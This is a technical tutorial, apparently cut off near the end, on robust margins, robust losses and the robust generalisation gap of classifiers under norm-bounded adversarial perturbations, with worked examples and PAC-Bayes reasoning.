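# The robust generalisation gap: robust margins, robust losses and the difference between training and test error under attack

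## Classifier scores, margins and adversarial examples

A classifier is a function that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, for example by naming the digit in a scan of handwriting. It learns from a training sample of labelled examples and usually has a higher error rate on inputs outside that sample. The difference between the two error rates is the generalisation gap. The robust generalisation gap is the same difference when an adversary may change every input slightly, within a stated limit, and an example counts as an error if any permitted change leads to a wrong prediction. *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization* (Farnia, Zhang and Tse, 2018) points out that this gap can be far greater than the ordinary one in deep neural networks trained to resist such attacks. Most of the tools for measuring the robust gap come from the ordinary theory of classification.

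### Scores and margins

Let $x$ be an input, say an image written out as a list of pixel values, and let $w$ stand for all the weights of the classifier, the numbers that training adjusts. For each class $j$ the classifier computes a score $f_w(x)[j]$, and its prediction is the class with the highest score. In a feedforward neural network, the kind that most of the theory treats, the scores come out of a chain of matrix multiplications:

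$$f_w(x) = W_d\,\phi(W_{d-1}\cdots\phi(W_1x)\cdots)$$

The matrices $W_1,\dots,W_d$ hold the weights, and $\phi$ is a simple nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Unlike probabilities, scores can be negative and have no natural unit.

The margin is the score of the true class $y$ minus the highest score of any other class:

$$M(f_w(x),y) = f_w(x)[y] - \max_{j\neq y} f_w(x)[j]$$

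The margin is positive when the prediction is correct and negative when another class scores higher than the correct one. A tie gives zero, which the losses below count as an error. The pairwise margin $M(i,j)$ is the score of class $i$ minus the score of class $j$, regardless of which class is correct.

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a cat the scores 4.1 for cat, 3.3 for dog and −0.6 for frog. It predicts "cat". The pairwise margins are $M(\text{cat},\text{dog}) = 0.8$ and $M(\text{cat},\text{frog}) = 4.7$, and the margin is the smaller one, 0.8. If the photograph had shown a dog and produced the same scores, the margin would have been 3.3 − 4.1 = −0.8.

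Pairwise margins are easier to use in proofs than the margin itself, because $M(i,j)$ always compares the same two scores, while the strongest rival class can change when the image or the weights change. If no score moves by more than $a$, no pairwise margin moves by more than $2a$. The margin is the smallest of the pairwise margins between the true class and its rivals, so it also moves by at most $2a$.

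A margin of 0.8 means little by itself, though. Multiplying the last weight matrix by ten makes every score, and so every margin, ten times larger without changing any prediction. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, encountered this problem when they trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, once with the true labels and once with random ones. The raw margins at the end of training were similar in the two cases. Only dividing them by a measure of the size of the weights showed that the random labels were the harder problem.

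### The margin loss and the standard generalisation gap

Counting the examples with small margins gives the margin loss. For a threshold $\gamma \ge 0$, the expected margin loss is the probability that a fresh example from the data distribution has a margin of at most $\gamma$, and the empirical margin loss is the share of the $m$ training examples of which that is true:

$$L_\gamma(f_w) = \Pr\big(M(f_w(x),y)\le\gamma\big), \qquad \hat L_\gamma(f_w) = \frac{1}{m}\,\#\{i : M(f_w(x_i),y_i)\le\gamma\}$$

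At $\gamma = 0$ these are the ordinary error rates. Nobody has the whole distribution, so in practice we estimate the first on a held-out test set. Raising $\gamma$ never lowers the loss. For example, if five training examples have margins −0.8, 0.3, 0.8, 2.1 and 4.0, the empirical loss is 20% at $\gamma = 0$, 40% at $\gamma = 0.5$ and 60% at $\gamma = 1$, although the classifier gets the same four examples right in each case.

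The generalisation gap is most simply defined as $L_0 - \hat L_0$, the error on new data minus the error on the training data, but much of the theory applies a margin threshold to the training term alone. *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization Bounds for Graph Neural Network* (Sun and Lin, 2024) defines the generalisation error this way, as $L_0 - \hat L_\gamma$, which is the form of the standard generalisation gap that margin bounds control. It is never larger than $L_0 - \hat L_0$ and can be negative. If the classifier with the five margins above had an error of 30% on new data, the first gap would be 10 percentage points and the second, at $\gamma = 0.5$, would be −10. A small value of $L_0 - \hat L_\gamma$ therefore doesn't show that training and test error are close, but it does give a ceiling on the test error, $\hat L_\gamma$ plus the gap.

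The lopsided definition has a purpose. A training example counts as correct only if it clears the threshold, while on new data any positive margin will do, and a proof can spend the difference. The argument in Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, shows where it goes. Their starting point is a PAC-Bayes theorem, a type of result that bounds the average error of classifiers drawn at random from some distribution. Training, however, delivers one particular network. To get from the average to that network, they add random noise to its weights and keep the noise small enough that, at least half the time, no score on any input moves by as much as $\gamma/4$. They then discard the noise that breaks this limit. Under the noise that remains, every pairwise margin moves by less than $\gamma/2$, and three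 steps follow:

1. If the trained network misclassifies a new example, the noisy network has a margin below $\gamma/2$ on it. So $L_0$ of the trained network is at most $L_{\gamma/2}$ of the noisy one.
2. The PAC-Bayes theorem bounds the average of $L_{\gamma/2}$ over the noisy networks by the average of $\hat L_{\gamma/2}$ plus a complexity term.
3. If a noisy network has a margin of at most $\gamma/2$ on a training example, the trained network has a margin of at most $\gamma$ there. So $\hat L_{\gamma/2}$ of the noisy network is at most $\hat L_\gamma$ of the trained one.

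The first half of $\gamma$ pays for leaving the trained network and the second half for coming back to it. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the training set, the result is

$$L_0(f_w) \le \hat L_\gamma(f_w) + 4\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(w+u\,\|\,P)+\ln(6m/\delta)}{m-1}}$$

where $u$ is the noise, $P$ is a distribution over weights chosen without reference to the training data, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how far the noisy weights lie from $P$. With $\gamma = 0$ there would be no room for noise and the argument would not start.

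A larger threshold $\gamma$ allows more noise, which reduces the KL term, but it also means that more training examples count as errors. In the bound that Neyshabur and colleagues derive for ReLU networks, the second term is proportional to $1/\gamma$ and grows with the norms of the weight matrices. This solves the problem of units, because scaling up the last layer increases the margins and the norms together and leaves their ratio unchanged.

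The asymmetry is more than a convenience of this one proof. In *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important than...*, a 1996 conference paper, Peter Bartlett compared his margin bound with older bounds that use only the proportion of training errors. For some distributions, the complexity term in those older bounds cannot be improved by more than logarithmic factors if the learner uses only the error count. A learner that also uses the number of "distinctly correct" examples, those on the right side by at least $\gamma$, can do better.

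### Adversarial examples and norm balls

A network can classify an image correctly with a large margin and still misclassify images very close to it. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took correctly classified images and used numerical optimisation to search for the smallest change that would make the network assign each one to a chosen wrong class. They found such changes for every sample they tried on every network they studied. The changes were often too small for a person to notice, and they named the altered images adversarial examples.

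Their results on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, are more useful for comparing training and test error. One small network had a training error of 0% and a test error of 1.64%, so its generalisation was excellent by the measures of the previous section. Yet changes with an average size of 0.058 per pixel (root mean square, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1) reduced its accuracy *on the training set* to zero. Random noise does far less damage. In one of their illustrations, noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes are more damaging because their direction is chosen so that many tiny changes push a score the same way and add up. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) notes that linear classifiers have the same problem, so depth is not essential to it.

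To turn "too small to notice" into mathematics, researchers measure the change with a norm. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still uses the plain version: an adversarial example $\tilde x$ is a natural-looking input, made from a real example $x$ by a well-crafted change, for which the network gives a wrong output although $\|x-\tilde x\|$ is very small. Fixing a budget $\varepsilon$ for that distance gives a norm ball, the set of all $x'$ with $\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon$. Two norms dominate the literature. For a change $\delta = x'-x$ with entries $\delta_1,\delta_2,\dots$,

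$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i|\delta_i|$$

An $\ell_2$ ball limits the overall length of the change, while an $\ell_\infty$ ball limits the change to each input value, and the values can all change at once.

The usual budget on CIFAR-10 is $\varepsilon = 8/255$ in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this budget allows every red, green and blue value to change by up to 8 levels either way. For example, a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. Some papers give the same budget as 8, in pixel levels, and others as 0.031, on a scale from 0 to 1.

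The $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ balls allow very different changes to an image. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in all. Changing every value by 8/255 produces a perturbation of $\ell_2$ length $(8/255)\sqrt{3072}\approx 1.74$. An $\ell_2$ ball of that radius also allows a single pixel to change from black to white (length $\sqrt3\approx1.73$), which the $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 8/255 does not. A robustness figure therefore means little without its norm and pixel scale.

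Neither ball is a model of human vision. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) treat the $\ell_\infty$ ball as one natural stand-in for perceptual similarity and call for more comprehensive ones. They also point out that sensible budgets are limited, because an adversary who can change every pixel by more than half its range can turn any image into the same uniform grey, which leaves a classifier no information about the original.

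### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on the training examples small. The error count jumps from 0 to 1 and has no useful slope for an optimiser to follow, so practitioners use a smooth surrogate loss $\ell$ instead, usually cross-entropy. Cross-entropy converts the scores into probabilities, by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum, and takes minus the logarithm of the probability of the true class. For the cat photograph with scores 4.1, 3.3 and −0.6, that probability is about 0.69 and the loss about 0.38. The frog score slightly affects this loss but does not affect the margin.

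Adversarial training keeps the surrogate and adds a worst-case search inside the sum:

$$\min_w \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(f_w(x_i+\delta),y_i\big)$$

Mądry and colleagues read the formula as two nested problems. The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the permitted change that raises the loss most for fixed weights, and the outer minimisation is the defence, which adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. In practice, training alternates between the two. For each batch of training images, an attack algorithm computes perturbed versions against the current weights, and the optimiser then takes a step that lowers the loss on those versions. The attack is run again for the next batch because changes that caused errors under the old weights may not do so under the new ones.

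The perturbed images depend on the weights, so it is not obvious that this procedure descends on the min-max objective. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient at an exact solution of the inner problem gives a descent direction for the full objective if the loss is continuously differentiable. Networks with ReLU units do not meet this condition, and real attacks find only approximate solutions. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge both points and rely on experiments in which the adversarial loss still fell steadily.

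The sum in the formula runs over training examples only, but, as Farnia and colleagues observe, the aim is robustness on test samples as well. A network can learn to withstand attacks on its training images and still fail under the same attacks on new ones.

The definitions that measure this failure combine two older lines of work, margin theory and the min-max formulation of Mądry and colleagues. In margin theory, Bartlett's *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks* (1998) showed that when a network has small weights and a small squared error on its training patterns, its generalisation depends on the size of the weights rather than their number. Bartlett and colleagues later gave a margin bound for deep networks with many classes. Farnia and colleagues combined the two lines in 2018 by computing the margin loss on the perturbed images that a particular attack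 produces. *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Xiao, Sun and Luo, 2023) required the margin to hold over the whole norm ball. Sun and Lin based their robust loss for graph networks on the robust margin, the smallest margin that an input keeps under attack.

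## The robust margin operator

The margin $M(f_w(x),y)$ describes a classifier at a single input. To describe the same classifier under attack, let $A(x)$ be the attack set of $x$, the collection of altered versions of $x$ from which the adversary may choose. The robust margin is the smallest margin the classifier has anywhere in that set:

$$RM(f_w(x),y) = \inf_{x'\in A(x)} M(f_w(x'),y)$$

The infimum, written inf, is the greatest lower bound, meaning the largest number that none of the margins in the set falls below. When the set has a smallest margin, the infimum equals that margin. The label $y$ stays fixed while $x'$ varies, so the definition assumes that no permitted change alters the input's true class, for example from cat to dog.

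Xiao and colleagues state the definition for a norm ball and later let $A(x)$ be any reasonable constraint around $x$. Sun and Lin take the infimum over the set of graphs that an attack algorithm outputs. *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization for Message Passing Graph Neural Networks* (Liang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula for an attack set of graphs. The properties below hold for any non-empty $A(x)$, except those stated for a ball.

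The pairwise robust margin compares two fixed classes:

$$RM(f_w(x),i,j) = \inf_{x'\in A(x)}\big(f_w(x')[i]-f_w(x')[j]\big)$$

The cat photograph has a clean lead of 0.8 over dog and 4.7 over frog. Across all permitted changes, $RM(\text{cat},\text{dog})$ is the smallest lead over dog and $RM(\text{cat},\text{frog})$ is the smallest lead over frog. Different changes may produce the two minimums.

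Swapping the classes in a clean pairwise margin only reverses its sign, but swapping them in a robust one also changes which perturbation is the worst. For example, if the permitted perturbations can move the lead of cat over dog anywhere between −0.5 and 2.0, then $RM(\text{cat},\text{dog})=-0.5$ and $RM(\text{dog},\text{cat})=-2.0$. Both are negative because the adversary can make either class score higher than the other.

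### Exchanging the two minimisations

The robust margin for the true class equals the smallest of its pairwise robust margins:

$$RM(f_w(x),y) = \min_{j\neq y} RM(f_w(x),y,j)$$

On the left side, we find the strongest rival at each altered input and then the worst input. On the right side, we fix a rival, find the worst input for that rival, and then compare the rivals. To show that the order makes no difference, let $a$ be the left side and $b$ the right.

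1. Take any $x'$ in $A(x)$ and any rival $j$. The lead over $j$ at $x'$ is at least the margin at $x'$, which is at least $a$. Since this holds for every $x'$, $RM(f_w(x),y,j)\ge a$, and since it holds for every $j$, $b\ge a$.
2. Take any $x'$ in $A(x)$ again, and let $j$ be the strongest rival there. The margin at $x'$ equals the lead over $j$ at $x'$, which is at least $RM(f_w(x),y,j)$ and so at least $b$. Since this holds for every $x'$, $a\ge b$.

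The proof does not assume continuity or any particular shape for the attack set, but it does require both operations to be minimisations. The exchange works for the ordinary margin because a single rival scoring above the true class is enough to make the prediction wrong. If a prediction instead counted as correct whenever the true class had one of the two highest scores, the adversary would have to push two rivals above it with the same perturbation. Suppose the true class is cat, and one permitted change puts dog above cat and another puts frog above cat, but none does both. Each pairwise robust margin is then negative, but the prediction is always correct under the looser rule.

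It splits a problem with $K$ classes into $K-1$ simpler ones, each involving a single difference of scores. Researchers can also use it to prove results about pairwise robust margins and extend them to the true-class robust margin, as they do for clean margins.

We have to subtract the scores before searching for the worst input. If we instead find the lowest possible score of the true class and the highest possible score of each rival separately, and then subtract, the result is never higher than the robust margin and is often much lower, because it combines scores from different altered inputs. A change that lowers the score for cat may also lower the score for dog, so cat's lead over dog falls by less than the separate scores suggest.

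### Basic properties

If the attack set contains the unaltered input $x$, the robust margin is at most the clean margin, because the clean margin is then one of the values over which the infimum is taken. Every norm ball contains its centre, so the inequality holds for the $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks of the previous section. It can fail for a set that leaves out $x$, for example one that contains only one altered image on which the network is more confident.

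Enlarging the attack set never raises the robust margin, because the larger set still contains every point in the smaller one. For norm balls, $RM$ therefore starts at the clean margin when $\varepsilon=0$ and never increases as the budget $\varepsilon$ grows. The same argument relates robust margins under different norms. The $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 8/255 around a CIFAR-10 image lies inside the $\ell_2$ ball of radius 1.74 and contains the $\ell_2$ ball of radius 8/255. The robust margin over the $\ell_\infty$ ball is therefore at least the robust margin over the larger $\ell_2$ ball and at most the robust margin over the smaller one. These two bounds are usually far apart, since the larger $\ell_2$ radius is about 55 times the smaller.

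If the scores are continuous functions of the input and $A(x)$ is closed and bounded, some input in $A(x)$ attains the infimum. This follows from the extreme value theorem, because the margin is one continuous function minus the maximum of finitely many others, and is therefore continuous. ReLU networks have continuous scores, and the ball $\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon$ is closed and bounded, so a worst image exists even if nobody can find it. In the graph attacks that Liang and colleagues study, the adversary may rewire the edges in any way and move each node's features by at most $\varepsilon$. A graph with a fixed number of nodes has finitely many possible wirings, each with a closed and bounded set of feature changes, so an attack set that contains all of these combinations also contains a worst graph.

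Under the same conditions, the robust margin is positive exactly when the classifier gets every input in $A(x)$ right. If the robust margin is positive, every margin is at least that large, so no allowed input can produce an error. Conversely, if every margin is positive, the robust margin is too, because it equals the margin at some input in $A(x)$.

The second half of this argument fails if the set is not closed. Suppose the input is $x=0$ in one dimension and the classifier's margin at $x'$ is $1-x'$. If the adversary may choose any $x'$ strictly between −1 and 1, every allowed input has a positive margin, but the infimum is zero. Since a margin of zero counts as an error, the formula would count an error that no allowed input causes. Including the endpoints fixes this, because the adversary can then choose $x'=1$, where the margin is zero. This is why definitions use $\le\varepsilon$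 rather than $<\varepsilon$.

A bound on how fast the scores change gives a lower limit on the robust margin. Suppose that $A(x)$ is a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ and that, within it, every lead of the true class over a rival is $L$-Lipschitz, which means that moving the input by a distance $t$ changes the lead by at most $Lt$. For any $x'$ in the ball and any rival $j$,

$$M(f_w(x'),y,j) \ge M(f_w(x),y,j)-L\|x'-x\| \ge M(f_w(x),y)-L\varepsilon$$

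Taking the smallest value over rivals and inputs gives

$$RM(f_w(x),y)\ge M(f_w(x),y)-L\varepsilon$$

Khazem (2026), in *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models*, uses this argument to derive a safe radius. If the constant $L$ is valid up to a distance $r$ from $x$, no perturbation shorter than both $r$ and $M/L$ can change a correct prediction. Because $L$ only has to hold near $x$, it can be much smaller than a constant for the whole input space. If we know only that each score is $L_f$-Lipschitz, the difference between two scores can change at a rate of up to $2L_f$, and the guaranteed radius drops to $M/(2L_f)$.

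### The closed form for linear classifiers

For a linear classifier and a norm ball, the robust margin has an exact formula. Let the score of class $j$ be $\langle w_j,x\rangle+b_j$, where $w_j$ is a weight vector, $b_j$ is a constant and the brackets denote the inner product. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the lead of class $i$ over class $j$ by $\langle w_i-w_j,\delta\rangle$, which doesn't depend on $x$. The adversary therefore only has to make this inner product as negative as the budget allows.

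The dual norm measures the best they can do. For a vector $v$,

$$\|v\|_* = \max_{\|u\|\le1}\langle v,u\rangle$$

Since the ball contains $-u$ whenever it contains $u$, the lowest value of $\langle v,\delta\rangle$ over $\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon$ is $-\varepsilon\|v\|_*$. Putting $v=w_i-w_j$ gives

$$RM(f_w(x),i,j)=M(f_w(x),i,j)-\varepsilon\|w_i-w_j\|_*$$

and the exchange of minimisations extends this to the true class:

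$$RM(f_w(x),y)=\min_{j\neq y}\Big(M(f_w(x),y,j)-\varepsilon\|w_y-w_j\|_*\Big)$$

The $\ell_2$ norm is its own dual, and the worst perturbation has length $\varepsilon$ and points opposite to $w_y-w_j$. The dual of the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the $\ell_1$ norm, the sum of the absolute values of the entries, because the adversary can move every input value by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction reduces the margin. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) includes this $\ell_1$ term in its margin bound for multi-class linear classifiers. The bound counts a training example as an error if, for some wrong class $j$, the true class's score does not exceed the score of class $j$ by more than $\gamma+\varepsilon\|w_j-w_y\|_1$.

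The $\ell_1$ norm can be very large for images. Suppose that all 3,072 entries of $w_y-w_j$ on CIFAR-10 have the same absolute value $c$. An $\ell_\infty$ attack with budget 8/255 lowers the lead over class $j$ by $(8/255)\times3072\,c$, or about $96c$. If we instead add or subtract 8/255 at random for each input value, most of the changes cancel, and the lead typically moves by only about $1.7c$, less than a fiftieth as much.

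For deep networks the formula generally fails because the effect of $\delta$ depends on the input. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so the formula still holds if the whole ball lies inside one linear piece. Otherwise, as Yin and colleagues point out, finding the worst $\delta$ can be hard even with a single hidden layer, since the attacker has to maximise a function that may have many local maxima.

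*Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) avoids this difficulty by letting the adversary perturb the features that enter a final linear layer, which restores the closed form. The resulting robust margin applies to changes in those features, so it gives a guarantee about pixels only when combined with a bound on how far a change in pixels can move the features.

### A three-class example

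Consider a linear classifier on two input values, with no constants $b_j$ and with class weights

$$w_1=(2,0),\qquad w_2=(1,0),\qquad w_3=(0,3)$$

The input $x=(1,\,0.2)$ has true class 1. Classes 1, 2 and 3 score 2, 1 and 0.6, so the clean leads are 1 over class 2 and 1.4 over class 3. Class 2 is the runner-up, so the clean margin is 1.

The weight difference $w_1-w_2=(1,0)$ has an $\ell_2$ length of 1, and $w_1-w_3=(2,-3)$ has a length of $\sqrt{13}\approx3.606$. Each unit of $\ell_2$ budget therefore reduces the lead over class 2 by 1 and the lead over class 3 by about 3.6. Under $\ell_\infty$, the reductions are 1 and 5.

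| | Clean | $\ell_2$, $\varepsilon=0.2$ | $\ell_2$, $\varepsilon=0.5$ | $\ell_\infty$, $\varepsilon=0.2$ | $\ell_\infty$, $\varepsilon=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead over class 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Lead over class 3 | 1.4 | 0.679 | −0.403 | 0.4 | −1.1 |
| Margin for the true class | 1 | 0.679 | −0.403 | 0.4 | −1.1 |

Class 2 has a higher clean score than class 3, but at an $\ell_2$ budget of $\varepsilon=0.2$ the robust margin against class 3 is already smaller than the margin against class 2. The two margins are equal at $\varepsilon\approx0.153$. By $\varepsilon=0.5$, the adversary can make the classifier predict class 3 but cannot raise the score of class 2 above that of class 1.

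An attacker who targets only class 2, the runner-up on the clean input, misses this error. The best $\ell_2$ perturbation against class 2 is $(-0.5,\,0)$, which moves the input to $(0.5,\,0.2)$ and changes the scores to 1, 0.5 and 0.6, so the prediction is still class 1. The best perturbation against class 3 is about $(-0.277,\,0.416)$, which moves the input to $(0.723,\,0.616)$ and changes the scores to 1.445, 0.723 and 1.848. Class 3 then wins by 0.403, as the formula predicts. Both perturbations use the whole budget.

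The example also shows how loose the cruder bounds are. At $\varepsilon=0.2$, the lowest possible score of class 1 is 1.6 and the highest possible score of each rival is 1.2. Subtracting these gives 0.4, compared with the true robust margin of 0.679. The Lipschitz bound uses one constant for both rivals, 3.606, and gives $1-0.721=0.279$. If we knew only that no individual score changes faster than 3 per unit of distance, the constant would be 6 and the bound would be −0.2, which is too loose to show that the input is safe. Most of this looseness comes from applying the larger constant needed for class 3 to the smaller margin over class 2. Using a separate constant for each rival, $L_j=\|w_1-w_j\|_2$, gives the exact robust margin here because the classifier is linear.

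The closed form carries over to losses that depend on the margin alone and never rise as it grows, since the input with the smallest margin then has the largest loss. The multi-class hinge loss, $\max(0,1-M)$, is one example, and its worst value over the ball is $\max(0,1-RM)$. Cross-entropy has the same property with two classes, where it equals $\log(1+e^{-M})$, but with three or more classes it depends on all the scores together. One perturbation then has to trade off its effects on several rivals, and *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* finds no closed form of the same kind. Its substitute is an upper bound that gives each rival its own worst perturbation:

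$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(f_w(x+\delta),y)\le\log\Big(1+\sum_{j\neq y}e^{-RM(f_w(x),y,j)}\Big)$$

For the three-class example at an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, the bound is 1.132, and the largest loss a single perturbation can cause is about 1.095. The difference is small here because the worst directions for the two rival classes are less than 60 degrees apart.

### Score units and input units

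The robust margin is a number of score units, although the budget that produces it is a distance between inputs. A separate quantity, the distance to the decision boundary, measures how far the input must move before the classifier makes an error:

$$r(x,y)=\inf\{\|x'-x\| : M(f_w(x'),y)\le0\}$$

Some papers also call this distance the margin. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness* (2019), for instance, starts from the smallest perturbation that flips a prediction and defines an example's margin in input space. Such a margin is a length, so it is not directly comparable with a robust margin of 0.679, which is a difference of scores.

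The two quantities agree about whether an input is safe. With continuous scores and a closed ball of radius $\varepsilon$, the robust margin is positive exactly when the boundary distance is greater than $\varepsilon$. For a linear classifier, setting each pairwise robust margin to zero and solving for the budget gives the distance directly:

$$r(x,y)=\min_{j\neq y}\frac{M(f_w(x),y,j)}{\|w_y-w_j\|_*}$$

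This formula applies to a correctly classified input and rival classes whose weights differ from $w_y$. In the three-class example, the $\ell_2$ distance is $1/1=1$ to the boundary with class 2 and $1.4/3.606\approx0.388$ to the boundary with class 3, so $r\approx0.388$.

The class that determines the robust margin need not be the one with the nearest decision boundary. At a budget of 0.1, the robust lead is 0.9 over class 2 and 1.039 over class 3, so class 2 determines the robust margin, even though the boundary with class 3 is much closer. This can happen because the robust margin at one small budget measures how much of the lead is left but not how fast it shrinks as the budget grows.

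A Lipschitz constant converts a margin into a distance. If the leads of the true class are $L$-Lipschitz in a large enough region and the robust margin over a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ is positive, the boundary is at least $\varepsilon+RM/L$ away. This is because a point at distance $t$ outside the ball lies within $t$ of some point in the ball, so its margin is at least $RM-Lt$. In the example, $L=3.606$ and the clean margin guarantees a distance of only 0.277. The robust margin at $\varepsilon=0.2$ guarantees $0.2+0.679/3.606\approx0.388$, which is the exact distance to the boundary.

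Scaling up the scores increases the robust margin in proportion, as it does the clean margin, but doesn't move the decision boundary. If we multiply all the weights in the example by 10, the robust margin at $\varepsilon=0.2$ rises from 0.679 to 6.79, while the distance to the boundary stays at 0.388. With a threshold of $\gamma=1$, the example would fail before the change and pass after it, even though both classifiers are equally vulnerable to attack.

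Setting a target for the margin during training has the same weakness. Khazem's method penalises clean margins below 1, but a network could reach that target just by increasing its scores. The method also penalises changes in the predicted probabilities under mild noise and blur. Khazem compares networks by the ratio of margin to sensitivity, which doesn't change when the scores are scaled. But the measured sensitivity is an average over random noise, not a Lipschitz constant, and Khazem acknowledges that stability under sampled changes doesn't imply a small worst-case constant. The ratio can therefore be used to rank networks, but not as a safe radius.

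For deep networks, the norms of the weight matrices provide a natural scale. The spectral norm $\|W\|_2$ is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. As part of a proof about graph convolutional networks, Sun and Lin derive a ceiling on the size of any pairwise robust margin:

$$|RM(f_w(x),i,j)|\le2(B+\varepsilon)\prod_{k=1}^d\|W_k\|_2$$

where $B$ limits the norm of the clean input and $d$ is the number of layers. Suppose $B+\varepsilon=10$. If the product of the norms is 5, robust margins can be as large as 100 in principle, and $\gamma=1$ is a mild requirement. If the product is 0.01, no robust margin can exceed 0.2, and every example fails at $\gamma=1$, however well the network withstands attacks.

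Some changes in the size of the weights leave the scores unchanged, and a good scale must allow for this. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer by 10 and dividing the next by 10 does not change the function. Xiao and colleagues use this kind of rescaling in their proof to give all layers the same spectral norm. It keeps the product of the norms the same but can change their sum. For example, if norms of 2 and 3 become 20 and 0.3, the product is still 6, but the sum rises from 5 to 20.3.

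Dividing a clean margin by twice the product of the spectral norms also gives a guaranteed $\ell_2$ distance to the boundary, because the product bounds how fast any score can change. The guarantee is usually pessimistic. The three-class example has one weight matrix with a spectral norm of 3, which gives a distance of $1/6\approx0.167$, less than half of the true 0.388. With many layers, the guarantee can fall much further below the true distance, since the product is how much an input change would grow if every layer stretched it by the maximum amount.

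## What the attack set contains and whether it depends on the model

Every robust margin calculated above used a norm ball, which depends on the input, the norm and the budget but not on the model. The literature also uses algorithmic sets, which contain the altered inputs that an attack computes from the model's current weights. Below, $A(x)$ denotes a fixed set, one that does not depend on the model, and $A_w(x)$ denotes the algorithmic set for weights $w$. The formula for the robust margin is the same for both, but the results can be very different, and in one example below they differ in sign.

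### Fixed sets

Most fixed sets are norm balls. *Does Order Matter* (2026), for example, defines a regression model's adversarial loss at $x$ as the largest squared error over the closed Euclidean ball of radius $\rho$ around $x$. Both terms of its robust generalisation gap use the same radius.

Xiao and colleagues point out that real attackers need not keep their changes within a norm ball. Their bound for a general constraint set $C(x)$ requires only that the altered inputs have norm at most some $D$. For a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around inputs of norm at most $B$, $D = B+\varepsilon$.

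$D$ limits the norm of an altered input, not its distance from the original. Suppose $C(x)$ contains every copy of a 32 × 32 image shifted by up to two pixels horizontally and vertically, with pixels that leave one edge re-entering at the opposite edge. Shifting only rearranges the pixel values, so the norm stays the same and $D=B$. Yet shifting a checkerboard of one-pixel squares horizontally by one pixel swaps black and white everywhere, which changes each pixel by about 32 times the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. The shifted copy therefore lies outside any small ball around the original, though a person would hardly notice the difference.

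The set of shifts has 25 members, so it is also a finite list. *Improved Generalization Bounds for Robust Learning* (Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour, 2018) uses such lists, giving each input $x$ a set $\rho(x)$ of at most $k$ possible corruptions. It assumes no metric, so a corrupted input may belong to a different space from the original. The training examples are clean, but the learner can consult $\rho$ during training. At test time the adversary may corrupt every input, whereas in the older malicious-noise model it can change examples arbitrarily but reaches only a small fraction of them. The model suits spam filtering if each message has a limited number of known disguises. Finding the robust margin takes at most $k$ evaluations of the classifier and no optimisation.

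The list is fixed, but the adversary's choice from it depends on the model. In the setting of Attias and colleagues, the learner may draw a classifier at random from a mixture, and the adversary picks the corruption that is worst for the mixture as a whole. Suppose a message has two disguises, and one filter misses only the first while another misses only the second. Either filter alone has a robust loss of 1 on this message. An even mixture has a robust loss of ½, because each disguise gets past it half the time.

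A union of sets covers several kinds of attack at once. An example on CIFAR-10 is the union of the $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 8/255 and the $\ell_2$ ball of radius 0.5. Neither ball contains the other, because the $\ell_2$ ball lets a single colour value change by 0.5 and the $\ell_\infty$ ball allows changes with an $\ell_2$ norm of up to 1.74. The robust margin over the union is the smaller of the two robust margins, so an example fails on the union if it fails on either ball. If 30% of examples fail on the $\ell_\infty$ ball and 25% on the $\ell_2$ ball, the loss over the union is between 30% and 55%. The exact loss depends on how many examples fail on both balls, which can't be worked out from the two separate figures. The general result of Xiao and colleagues also covers unions, with $D$ equal to the larger of the two ceilings.

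### Algorithmic sets

Finding the worst perturbation in a ball is generally intractable for a deep network. Farnia and colleagues therefore study three attacks that use the gradient of the training loss:

- The fast gradient method (FGM) replaces the loss with its linear approximation at $x$ and takes the perturbation within the budget that raises this approximation most. In the $\ell_2$ norm, that is a step of length $\varepsilon$ along the gradient. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, every input value moves by $\varepsilon$ in the direction given by the sign of its gradient entry.
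- The projected gradient method (PGM) takes $r$ smaller steps of size $\alpha$, recomputes the gradient after each one, and moves back into the ball whenever a step leaves it.
- Wasserstein risk minimisation (WRM) has no ball. It looks for the $\delta$ that maximises $\ell(f_w(x+\delta),y)-\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\delta\|^2$, so a perturbation can be of any length, but longer ones incur a larger penalty.

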